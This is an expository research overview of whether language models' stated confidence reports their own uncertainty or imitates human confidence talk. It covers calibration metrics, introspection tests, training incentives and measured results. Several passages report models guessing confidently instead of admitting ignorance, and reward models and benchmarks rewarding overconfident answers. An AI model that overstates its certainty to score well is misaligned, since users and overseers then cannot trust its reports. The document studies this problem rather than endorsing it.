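# Whether a language model's stated confidence reports its own uncertainty or imitates how people talk about confidence

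## Two explanations of stated confidence and how to tell them apart

A large language model asked how sure it is of an answer will usually give a figure such as "90%" or a phrase such as "fairly confident". Researchers call this stated confidence, or verbalized confidence. People rely on it because most deployed models do not expose their internal probabilities, so asking the model is often the only option. It remains unsettled whether the reply carries information about the model's own uncertainty or only resembles what a person would write in the same place. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length overview, describes the evidence as mixed on the wider question of whether models have any special access to their own inner states.

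Suppose someone asks a model what a hare's nest is called, and it correctly answers "form" and adds "Confidence: 90%". The number could come from at least four places.

A model's stated confidence could be an imitation of how people talk about confidence. Training text is full of people saying how sure they are, and a model that reproduces their habits will put a plausible number after a plausible answer, however likely that answer is to be right. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of work up to May 2025. They see good evidence that any correlation between accuracy and verbalized confidence comes from spurious features of the training data.

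The model could also infer the number from public cues, which are features of the question or answer that any reader could use. The hare question is short and has one accepted answer, which suggests it is easy, but it asks for a rare word, which suggests it is hard. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that people may report low confidence on questions that look difficult, whatever they actually know. This habit can make their reports more accurate, but that accuracy isn't evidence of introspection.

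The 90% could also be a readout of the probability the network assigned to "form" when it wrote the word. Or the network might separately evaluate the finished answer, checking how well "form" fits "hare's nest" using signals that had no part in choosing the word.

These possibilities reduce to two explanations. The first is that the number comes from imitation or inference from public cues. Neither needs information from inside the model that gave the answer, so a different model or a well-read person could arrive at the same number. The second is that the number reports the model's own uncertainty, most simply through a readout of the answer probability. Separate evaluation doesn't fit neatly under either explanation, because an outsider could also run any check that uses only the words of the question and the answer.

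A model's stated confidence probably draws on both sources. The model could learn from human writing to give round numbers near the top of the scale, while an internal signal determines whether it says 90% or 60%. The question is then how much each source contributes, and whether public cues leave anything unexplained.

### Signals of confidence

Language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that did follow. After "The name for a hare's nest is", a network might assign 0.7 to "form" and 0.1 to "burrow". A model produces the statement "Confidence: 90%" in the same way, because "90" was a likely token at that point in the text, and the difficulty is finding out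 what made it likely.

Researchers have other ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defined two of the signals below, P(True) and P(IK), short for "probability that I know". The values shown are invented.

| Signal | How researchers obtain it | Value for the hare question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Read off the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer | 0.7 on "form" |
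| Sampling consistency | Draw many answers to the same question and count how often they agree | 8 of 10 answers are "form" |
| P(True) | Show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability on "True" | 0.85 |
| P(IK) | Train an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number or phrase and read the text | "90%" |

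The signals can disagree, even for one model and one question. The answer probability measures something narrower than belief in a claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that it expresses uncertainty over strings of tokens, so when a claim has many wordings, each may have a low probability. For example, a model that would name the right first president every time still divides its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington".

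### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average departure from this. The usual method, which appears in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), sorts answers into buckets by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and averages the gaps, weighted by bucket size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

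Discrimination is a different property, which is whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% and one wrong answer has 70%, the right answer has higher confidence in two of the three pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average.

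A model can have a perfect ECE and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right and prints "80%" every time, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead printed 20% on every right answer and 10% on every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE 0.66. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case in two released models. Google's Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.06, but worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.65. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) points out that ECE alone does not reveal which models "know what they don't know".

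High accuracy makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart. Park and colleagues observe that a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can be right 90% of the time about whether it knows the answer by always replying "yes" when asked. In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash replied "yes" to 96% of trivia questions, and its replies matched whether it answered correctly on 91% of them, the highest figure among three proprietary models. It ranked last of the three on a measure that corrects for the tendency to reply "yes".

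The choice of signal matters too. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80 for recalibrated answer probabilities across two question sets, and between 0.51 and 0.68 for the same models' stated confidence. The two signals were only partly correlated, which is evidence against the simplest readout explanation, that stated confidence just copies the answer probability.

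### Access to a state and computation about it

Philosophers call the special way in which people know their own minds privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person knows of directly but others must infer from a facial expression, a remark or a measurement. The paper sets two conditions for privileged access in a language model: the model can recover the quantity in question because its internal states encode it, and an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

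*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection in a model as getting information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge could run using the same amount of computation or less. The paper gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows the subject the thermometer reading when they wake. The subject then correctly reports a fever, but anybody in the room could have done the same. Similarly, a model that rereads its question, judges it easy and prints 90% is doing something that anyone who read the question could do.

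The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish give a looser definition of introspection, which requires only that a system represent its current mental states in a way that it can use to control its behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses both definitions and favors the stricter one.

For stated confidence, privileged access means information about the model's own state that improves its reports and that an otherwise equally informed outsider lacks. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides a network's internal state into public information, such as the topic and the kinds of entity in the question, and private information, such as whether the network retrieved the fact from memory.

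A separate distinction, from research on human decisions, concerns how the confidence number arises. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) gives it a mathematical form. A person watches a stimulus, reports whether it moves left or right, and rates their confidence in that choice. Let X_act be the internal evidence that drives the choice, and X_conf the evidence behind the confidence rating. In a first-order model these are the same variable, and confidence is the probability that the choice was right given that evidence. In a second-order model they are distinct samples with correlation ρ. The person then works out confidence from X_conf, the choice just made, and beliefs about how noisy and how correlated the samples are, using the same calculation as for rating somebody else's choice. If ρ is 1 and the samples are equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to the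 first-order one.

When a person chooses between two options, first-order confidence in the choice cannot fall below 0.5, because stronger evidence for the other option would have led them to choose it instead. Second-order confidence can fall below 0.5, so a person may press a button and immediately realize it was the wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, where first-order confidence comes from the token probabilities that produced the answer and second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of that answer. The 0.5 floor doesn't apply to open questions, which have many possible answers. The most likely answer may have a probability of only 0.3, so low stated confidence doesn't prove that a model has detected a mistake.

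Whether a report uses privileged access is independent of whether it is first-order or second-order. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require both privileged access and second-order representation for introspection in the strong sense. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal state passes a threshold (activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text). Such a rule would use private information without representing the model's states as states. Stated confidence that merely passed on the answer probability would also be first-order, but it would still report the model's own uncertainty. An evaluation of the answer from its words alone would be second-order but would use no privileged access. Whether stated confidence is self-report or imitation therefore depends on access.

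### Why good calibration cannot settle the question

Good calibration does not show that a model is reporting its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, wrote that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual". Kadavath and colleagues raised a related worry about P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question. Their training might instead teach the model to estimate how hard the question is in general.

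A small example shows how well general difficulty alone can predict whether a model is right. Models A and B answer the same 100 questions. A confidence report based only on the difficulty they share assigns 100% to questions both get right, 0% to questions both get wrong, and 50% to questions only one gets right.

| Group | Questions | Model A | Model B | Shared-difficulty confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
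| Both right | 70 | right | right | 100% |
| Both wrong | 10 | wrong | wrong | 0% |
| Only A right | 10 | right | wrong | 50% |
| Only B right | 10 | wrong | right | 50% |

This report is perfectly calibrated for A. All 70 answers at 100% are right, all 10 at 0% are wrong, and half of the 20 at 50% are right. Discrimination also looks excellent. A's 80 right and 20 wrong answers form 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The 70 right answers at 100% have higher confidence than all 20 wrong answers, which gives 1,400 pairs. The 10 right answers at 50% have higher confidence than the 10 wrong answers at 0%, which adds 100. They tie with the 10 wrong answers at 50%, and those 100 ties count half, which adds 50. The AUROC is therefore 1,550 / 1,600, or about 0.97.

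Yet the report contains no information specific to A. It fits B equally well, and on the 20 questions where the models differ, its AUROC is 0.5 for either one. A report based on complete knowledge of which questions A answers correctly would also have an ECE of zero, and its AUROC on the full set would be 1.00, only 0.03 higher. All of that improvement would come from those 20 questions.

Real models overlap about as much as A and B do. Ashuach and colleagues compared three models of seven to nine billion parameters and found that pairs were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. There is also evidence that actual reports mostly reflect shared difficulty. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 frontier models for yes-or-no judgments of whether they could solve given problems. On factual benchmarks,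 the judgments largely followed one common scale of difficulty, though models differed in how hard a problem had to be before they said no, and a model's judgments were roughly as informative about another model's performance as about its own. No real report sorts questions into the example's groups without error, but Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 is far below 0.97, and a model could reach a score of that size without private information.

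Bad calibration does not show which explanation is right either. Suppose model A stated 99% confidence in each of its right answers and 95% in each of its wrong ones. Its ECE would be about 0.20, which is poor, but it would rank every right answer above every wrong one, even on the 20 contested questions. The model would have information about which of its answers were right but express it on the wrong scale.

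### Tests that separate the explanations

Models sometimes find hard what people find easy, and the reverse. In these cases, confidence imitated from people should be a poor guide to the model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues mention that GPT-3 outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people on multiplication problems of the form 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied human confidence, it would be sure of the multiplication and hesitant about the quiz, whereas reporting its own chances of being right would produce the opposite pattern. Cases like this may be common. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how difficult test items were barely predicted which items the models themselves got wrong, with AUROCs around 0.55 for most of them.

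This test can distinguish a model's confidence from talk about what people find hard, but it can't rule out that the model has learned what language models in general find hard. Moran and Whiting think current models have roughly this general knowledge.

To test whether a model's stated confidence draws on privileged access to its own uncertainty, researchers give a second model the same questions and answers, along with a record of where the first model succeeded, and ask it to predict the first model's results. If the first model's own reports are more accurate than these predictions, the difference may come from privileged access. The comparison requires a second model that is about as capable and well informed as the first. A tie is weak evidence against privileged access if the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, because self-knowledge can then add little accuracy.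 Ashuach and colleagues therefore score their predictors on the questions where the models differ.

Experimenters can also change the model's internal state while leaving the text unchanged. An outsider reading the same question and answer would have no reason to revise the 90%, so if the stated figure changes, it depends on something inside the network. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* applies this logic to self-report in general. In its concept injection method, the experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept to the network and checks whether the model reports the concept before writing anything that would reveal it. Kumaran and colleagues apply the same logic to confidence by moving activations from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence one. These interventions show that a representation affects the output, but Singh and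 colleagues caution that this does not establish introspective access to it. For instance, an altered activation might change how the network registers the question's difficulty, which would change the stated confidence even though the report still relied on a cue available to an outside reader.

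## Whose uncertainty next-token training teaches a model to express

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text written mostly by people. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Pretraining rewards the model for reproducing what writers say about their confidence, which may differ from the model's own uncertainty. Post-training changes the rewards, but not always in a way that favors accurate reports of that uncertainty.

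### The pretraining loss

In pretraining, the network adjusts its probabilities to minimize a quantity called cross-entropy. If p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model's distribution, the loss is

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], averaged over texts x drawn from p.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss adds up one penalty per token. The lower the probability the model gave to the token the writer used, the larger the penalty.

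The average loss splits into two parts, L(p̂) = H(p) + KL(p‖p̂), where p is the distribution of what writers put next and p̂ is the model's prediction. The model cannot change H(p), the entropy of the text, because it depends only on how varied the writing is. KL(p‖p̂) measures how far the prediction is from the writers' distribution and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible prediction is p. If 70% of writers continue a sentence with "probably" and 30% with "definitely", the model's loss is lowest when it gives those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

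A real model cannot tell every context apart. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows that a predictor can be calibrated even if it gives the average answer for each group of inputs it fails to distinguish. For instance, a model that has learned nothing about two people will make the same prediction for both.

Pretraining also tends to make answer probabilities calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model gave too much total probability to the responses whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so a sufficiently flexible network should already have made that change during training. Calibration plots for GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated, and reinforcement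 learning made them less so.

A model is calibrated on the tokens of a confidence phrase if it writes "I'm certain" as often as writers do in similar contexts, whether or not it is usually right when it does.

### An obscure birthplace

Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about where a little-known engineer was born. It has learned enough to narrow the birthplace to Leeds, Lyon, Porto or Turin, and considers the four equally likely. The people who write such sentences are relatives and local historians who all know the answer. About 90% of them sound certain, and the other 10% add "I think" out of modesty, regardless of which city it is.

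The ideal predictor names each city 25% of the time, so it is right on a quarter of its attempts, yet it sounds certain on 90% of them. Its uncertainty shows in how its answers vary across repeated attempts, but not in its wording.

Pretraining would penalize a model for matching its tone to its accuracy. If the model sounded certain only 25% of the time, its average loss on the choice between sounding certain and hedging would be about 1.28 (using natural logarithms). If it copied the writers, who sound certain 90% of the time, the loss would be about 0.33. Having the model name a city before it expresses confidence doesn't help either. After producing "Turin", it predicts the next words as if a person had written "Turin", and the people who wrote about this engineer knew where she was born.

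Chatbots sometimes guess instead of saying they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 had also been through post-training, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem. The same paper analyzes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, in an idealized corpus where writers either give the correct answer or write "I don't know". It proves that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share estimates how often the model will encounter facts it has never seen. A model could avoid these errors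 by writing "I don't know" after every unfamiliar name, but it would then do so more often than the writers did and no longer match its training text.

### Writers who guess and hedge

In the birthplace example, all the writers know the answer. On many other questions people guess and say so, which teaches the model to associate hard questions with hedging.

Suppose that 95% of people answering easy trivia questions sound certain, but only 30% of people answering hard ones do. A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones will reproduce these rates. If it also gets 95% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and sees equal numbers of each, then about 79% of its certain-sounding answers will be right, compared with 34% of its hedged ones. Its tone would help a reader judge which answers to trust, even though it depended only on how hard the question looked, a cue available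 to anyone who reads the question.

The model's own knowledge can also affect the phrase. Suppose that half the writers know the engineer's birthplace and sound certain, and the other half pick one of the four cities at random and hedge. Every wrong city then comes from a guesser, so a model that knows the right city should predict a certain tone 80% of the time after that city and never after a wrong one. A model that doesn't know the right city should predict a certain tone 50% of the time after any of the four.

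The two models would therefore express different levels of confidence because they have different information about the engineer. But they use that information to infer what kind of person wrote the sentence. Any other model that had learned the birthplace would predict the same phrase, so the difference is not evidence of privileged access.

Human confidence phrases are also an imperfect guide to human uncertainty. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research showing that people hedge to be polite, especially to people of higher status, and when the consequences are serious. People may also overstate their confidence to persuade. The word "possible" can stand for probabilities from 17% to 89%. How people use numbers also depends on the kind of text. Ulmer and colleagues found that 100% was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations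 from people expressing absolute certainty, and that 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. A model that predicted writers perfectly would reproduce all these habits.

### Signals about the model's own answers

Every term in the pretraining loss compares a prediction with a token from the training text, so none depends on whether an answer the model produced was right. In the original birthplace example, a model that knows the city and a model that doesn't would both be trained to sound certain 90% of the time.

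The two models get different targets only if the training signal depends on their own outputs. A trainer could collect many answers from each model, grade them, and teach the model to state the share that were right. The target would be 25% for the ignorant model and 100% for the knowledgeable one. Alternatively, the trainer could ask for a confidence c with each answer and impose a penalty of (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. A model that is right a quarter of the time minimizes its average penalty by stating 25%, which gives a penalty of about 0.19, compared with 0.61 for stating 90%.

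Lin and colleagues used a version of the first method, labeling each answer with GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of question. Training on these labels directly teaches a model to express its own chance of being right, although, as with P(IK), the model may estimate that chance by judging how hard the question is.

### What a predicted probability leaves out

The probability a model assigns to an answer mixes several kinds of uncertainty, so stating it as the model's confidence would not always make sense. It can be low just because the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

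A low probability can also reflect real variation in the world or among writers. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a model may give heads a probability of 50% because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Similarly, a model might give each of four birthplaces 25% because it hasn't learned the answer, or because it has learned that biographers are evenly split among them. The predictions are identical, although the model has learned much more in the second case.

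Johnson and colleagues propose to separate these cases by training a model on pairs of independent responses to the same question. The model sees one response before it predicts the other. If it already knows how people respond, the first response tells it nothing new. If it doesn't, the first response helps, and the size of the improvement measures its ignorance. For a response y, they calculate

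V(y) = p(y) × [p(y given that the first response was y) − p(y)].

When all the biographers know the birthplace but the model doesn't, seeing one write "Turin" should raise the model's probability that the next will too from 25% to 100%. V is 0.25 × (1 − 0.25), or about 0.19. When biographers are evenly split and the model knows it, seeing one biographer's answer shouldn't change the model's prediction of the next one's, so V is zero.

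According to the paper, without such pairs one generally cannot tell how close a model's predictions are to the true distribution unless one makes assumptions about that distribution. Ordinary pretraining text may supply some pairs, such as in forum threads where several people answer the same question, but the loss does not require a model to put what it learns from them into words.

### Models as simulators of writers

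Predicting what a writer will say next often requires working out what the writer believes. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models do this in a limited way, by inferring properties of a text's likely author, which then affect what the models generate.

Andreas demonstrated this with a small artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling who wrote them. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could still identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the articles it produced were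 consistent with that type.

The network as a whole was not consistent about which statements were true. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on text from people with incompatible beliefs to hold, as a whole, a belief about any given claim. The beliefs belong to the individual authors it models. On this account, "I'm fairly sure" expresses the confidence of whichever author the text implies.

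A larger model can describe a belief that conflicts with what it has learned. In another of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, GPT-3 had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 had Pat expect the ball to land first, then explained why Pat was wrong.

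Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Such a character answers questions directly, so the model may do the same even when it has no information. They also consider a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. If it says France are the champions, it is giving the answer a well-informed person would have given in 2018.

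The birthplace error and the World Cup error may sound equally confident, but Shanahan and colleagues suggest telling them apart by sampling the model's answers repeatedly. The answers should vary widely if the model is making something up and stay much the same if it has stored outdated or incorrect information. Stated confidence that accurately reflected the model's own uncertainty would therefore be low for the birthplace and high for the World Cup, even though both answers are wrong. Stated confidence that imitated a knowledgeable assistant would be high for both.

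The role-play paper is mainly about models with only pretraining, and says it is unclear how further training affects its argument. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to current assistants. They propose that post-training refines a character called the Assistant, which the model builds from characters it learned in pretraining. Part of their evidence is that post-trained models reuse many internal representations from pretraining. They compare the model to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known the right temperature. Similarly, the Assistant might sound sure of a false claim because the model portrays the character as overconfident, or because the model itself has the fact wrong.

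Anthropic's researchers are unsure how complete this account is. Their summary of the work, *persona selection model*, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like simulated characters.

### Why a simulator might still track what it knows

A model that simulates writers could still develop an estimate of its own knowledge. To minimize its loss, it must put nearly all its probability on one city when it has learned where someone was born and spread it over several when it hasn't, so it has to distinguish the two situations in some form. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues point out in their proof that any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, by checking whether the probability it gives a statement exceeds a threshold. This classifier makes mistakes, but it shows that the model's probabilities already contain information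 about validity.

This information can also help a model predict what people write. In the example where half the writers guessed, a model that recognized the wrong cities could predict hedging better. If facts that are obscure to people are often obscure to the model too, the model's own uncertainty about a fact is a useful clue that the writer will hedge. Pretraining could then connect the model's uncertainty with hedging words, even though it only trains the model to predict human text.

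Post-training may strengthen the connection between a model's stated confidence and its own uncertainty by giving the model the role of an AI system that is honest about its limits. To portray that character convincingly, the model needs some estimate of the character's knowledge, which in this case is the network's own.

There is some evidence that a model forms an estimate of its own uncertainty during pretraining. Lin and colleagues found signs that GPT-3's ability to give calibrated confidence on new kinds of question depended on representations formed in pretraining, and that these correlated with uncertainty about its own answers. A small amount of further training might then be enough to teach a model to put this estimate into words. However, a released model may not use the estimate when somebody asks how sure it is.

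### How preference training changes the incentives

Many developers train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the assistant to produce responses that the second model scores higher. This process scores the assistant's own responses, so it could teach the assistant to express its own uncertainty. Whether it does depends on how often the raters notice mistakes.

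Suppose a hedged answer always scores 0.6, while a confident answer scores 1 unless the rater notices that it is wrong, and 0 if the rater does. If q is the model's chance of being right and d is the chance that the rater notices an error, a confident answer scores 1 − d(1 − q) on average. In the birthplace example, q is 0.25, so sounding certain scores higher on average whenever raters catch fewer than about 53% of errors. If raters catch every error, sounding certain scores higher only when the model's chance of being right is above 60%.

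Reward models appear to favor confidence. Ulmer and colleagues review two relevant studies. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that reward models scored plain statements above ones that expressed certainty, and gave negative scores to ones that expressed doubt. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that both a reward model and a model trained directly on preferences were biased toward high-certainty responses. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), using language models as judges can add to the problem because they tend to favor longer answers and may accept fluent errors.

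Example conversations used in post-training may push in the same direction. Ulmer and colleagues counted confidence expressions in four datasets of such conversations. In three, expressions that strengthen a claim outnumbered those that weaken it, although in most of the datasets the largest group of expressions was neutral or ambiguous.

These pressures may not affect every kind of confidence statement equally. The same review cites a finding by Tian and colleagues (2023) that preference training made answer probabilities less calibrated but made numerical statements of confidence better calibrated. A model may therefore learn to avoid "I think" in ordinary answers and still give informative numbers when a user asks for them.

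### How grading rewards guessing

Benchmarks create a separate incentive to guess. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any set of beliefs about the answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

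Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmark. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

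One proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question and penalize errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, for example, an error loses 3 points. To score well under several values of t, a model needs a usable estimate of its own accuracy.

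In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered normally, and then again with an extra check in which it produced two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30.

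Stating the scoring rule also helped without the comparison of two answers. On the scale that subtracts a point per error, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt did not mention scoring and 0.18 when it did. This suggests that it could identify some of the questions it was likely to get wrong, though it may have done so by recognizing hard questions. Comparing two answers raised the score further, which suggests that, as in the birthplace example, the variation among a model's answers contained information about its uncertainty that a single response did not express.

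The proof about guessing concerns abstention and applies less to stated confidence. Under accuracy scoring, a model that answers "Turin, 25% sure" may still get full credit if the answer is Turin. Such scoring doesn't reward abstaining, but it leaves the stated number untrained rather than rewarding a false one.

### What each account predicts

The accounts of training lead to different expectations about experiments. The table compares three sources of stated confidence in their pure forms.

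| Experiment | Imitation of the implied writer | Learned link between difficulty and hedging | Estimate of the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the speaker described in the prompt but keep the answer | Confidence changes with the speaker | Little change | Little change |
| Compare equally hard-looking questions on which the model's answers are stable or scattered | No difference | No difference | Higher confidence where answers are stable |
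| Train the model on its own graded answers, then test it on a new subject | Little improvement | Improvement if the same signs of difficulty apply | Improvement even if they don't |
| Ask an equally informed second model to predict which answers are right | It does at least as well | It does about as well | It does worse |

Models probably mix these sources, and failing one test does not rule out the other sources. For example, a model might estimate its own knowledge well and still sound more certain when the prompt casts it as an expert.

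If post-training only raises stated confidence by a similar amount across all answers, calibration will suffer but discrimination will not. If it pushes nearly every statement to the top of the scale, discrimination will suffer too, even if the network still represents some answers as more doubtful than others.

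## Stated confidence measured in models as they are released

Preference training could leave a model's stated confidence better or worse than the probabilities behind its answers. Researchers have compared the two by prompting released models, without training them further. Two studies from 2023 reached compatible conclusions, although they appear to contradict each other.

### Two early studies

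Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five preference-trained assistants, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, on about 2,800 questions. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). In the basic version of the test, a model gave its answer and the probability that the answer was right in one reply. Many of the models didn't expose token probabilities, so the researchers compared stated confidence with sampling consistency, the share of ten sampled answers to a question that matched the most common one.

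The table gives the ECE for two of the models, and a lower ECE is better. For the last column, each model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the ECE uses only its top guess.

| Model and question set | Sampling consistency | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
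| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

When each model gave one guess, GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampling consistency on all three datasets, but Claude 1's was better only on trivia. Listing alternatives improved both models' calibration on the two harder datasets, much as considering other answers makes people less overconfident.

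Stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than sampling consistency but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. On trivia, sampling consistency scored higher on this measure, 0.950 to 0.937 for GPT-4 and 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1. Stated confidence was better calibrated there because its numbers were on a better scale, not because it ranked the answers better.

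In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight question sets that included arithmetic, common sense, law and business ethics, and found that the models were persistently overconfident. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's stated confidence was not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

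Sampling consistency did much better than stated confidence on some tasks. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while agreement among five sampled answers reached 0.93. Still, stated confidence seemed to contain some information that agreement lacked, because weighting GPT-4's sampled answers by it improved AUROC on five of six question sets. On the sixth, GSM8K, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.41.

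Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with another signal from the same model, while Xiong and colleagues examined whether it was good enough to rely on. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence was better than its sampling consistency but still had an ECE of 0.35.

The tasks also differed. GPT-3.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.66 on GSM8K with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Asking it to reason first reduced the error to 0.10, mainly because its confidence was already high and it now got many more problems right.

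### Later models

Overconfidence on hard questions persisted in the next generation of models. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked GPT-4o for an answer and a confidence rating on multiple-choice science questions. It got 95% of high school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, but only 35% of expert-level chemistry questions, with an ECE of 0.49. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, it was right 31% of the time and stated an average confidence of 87%.

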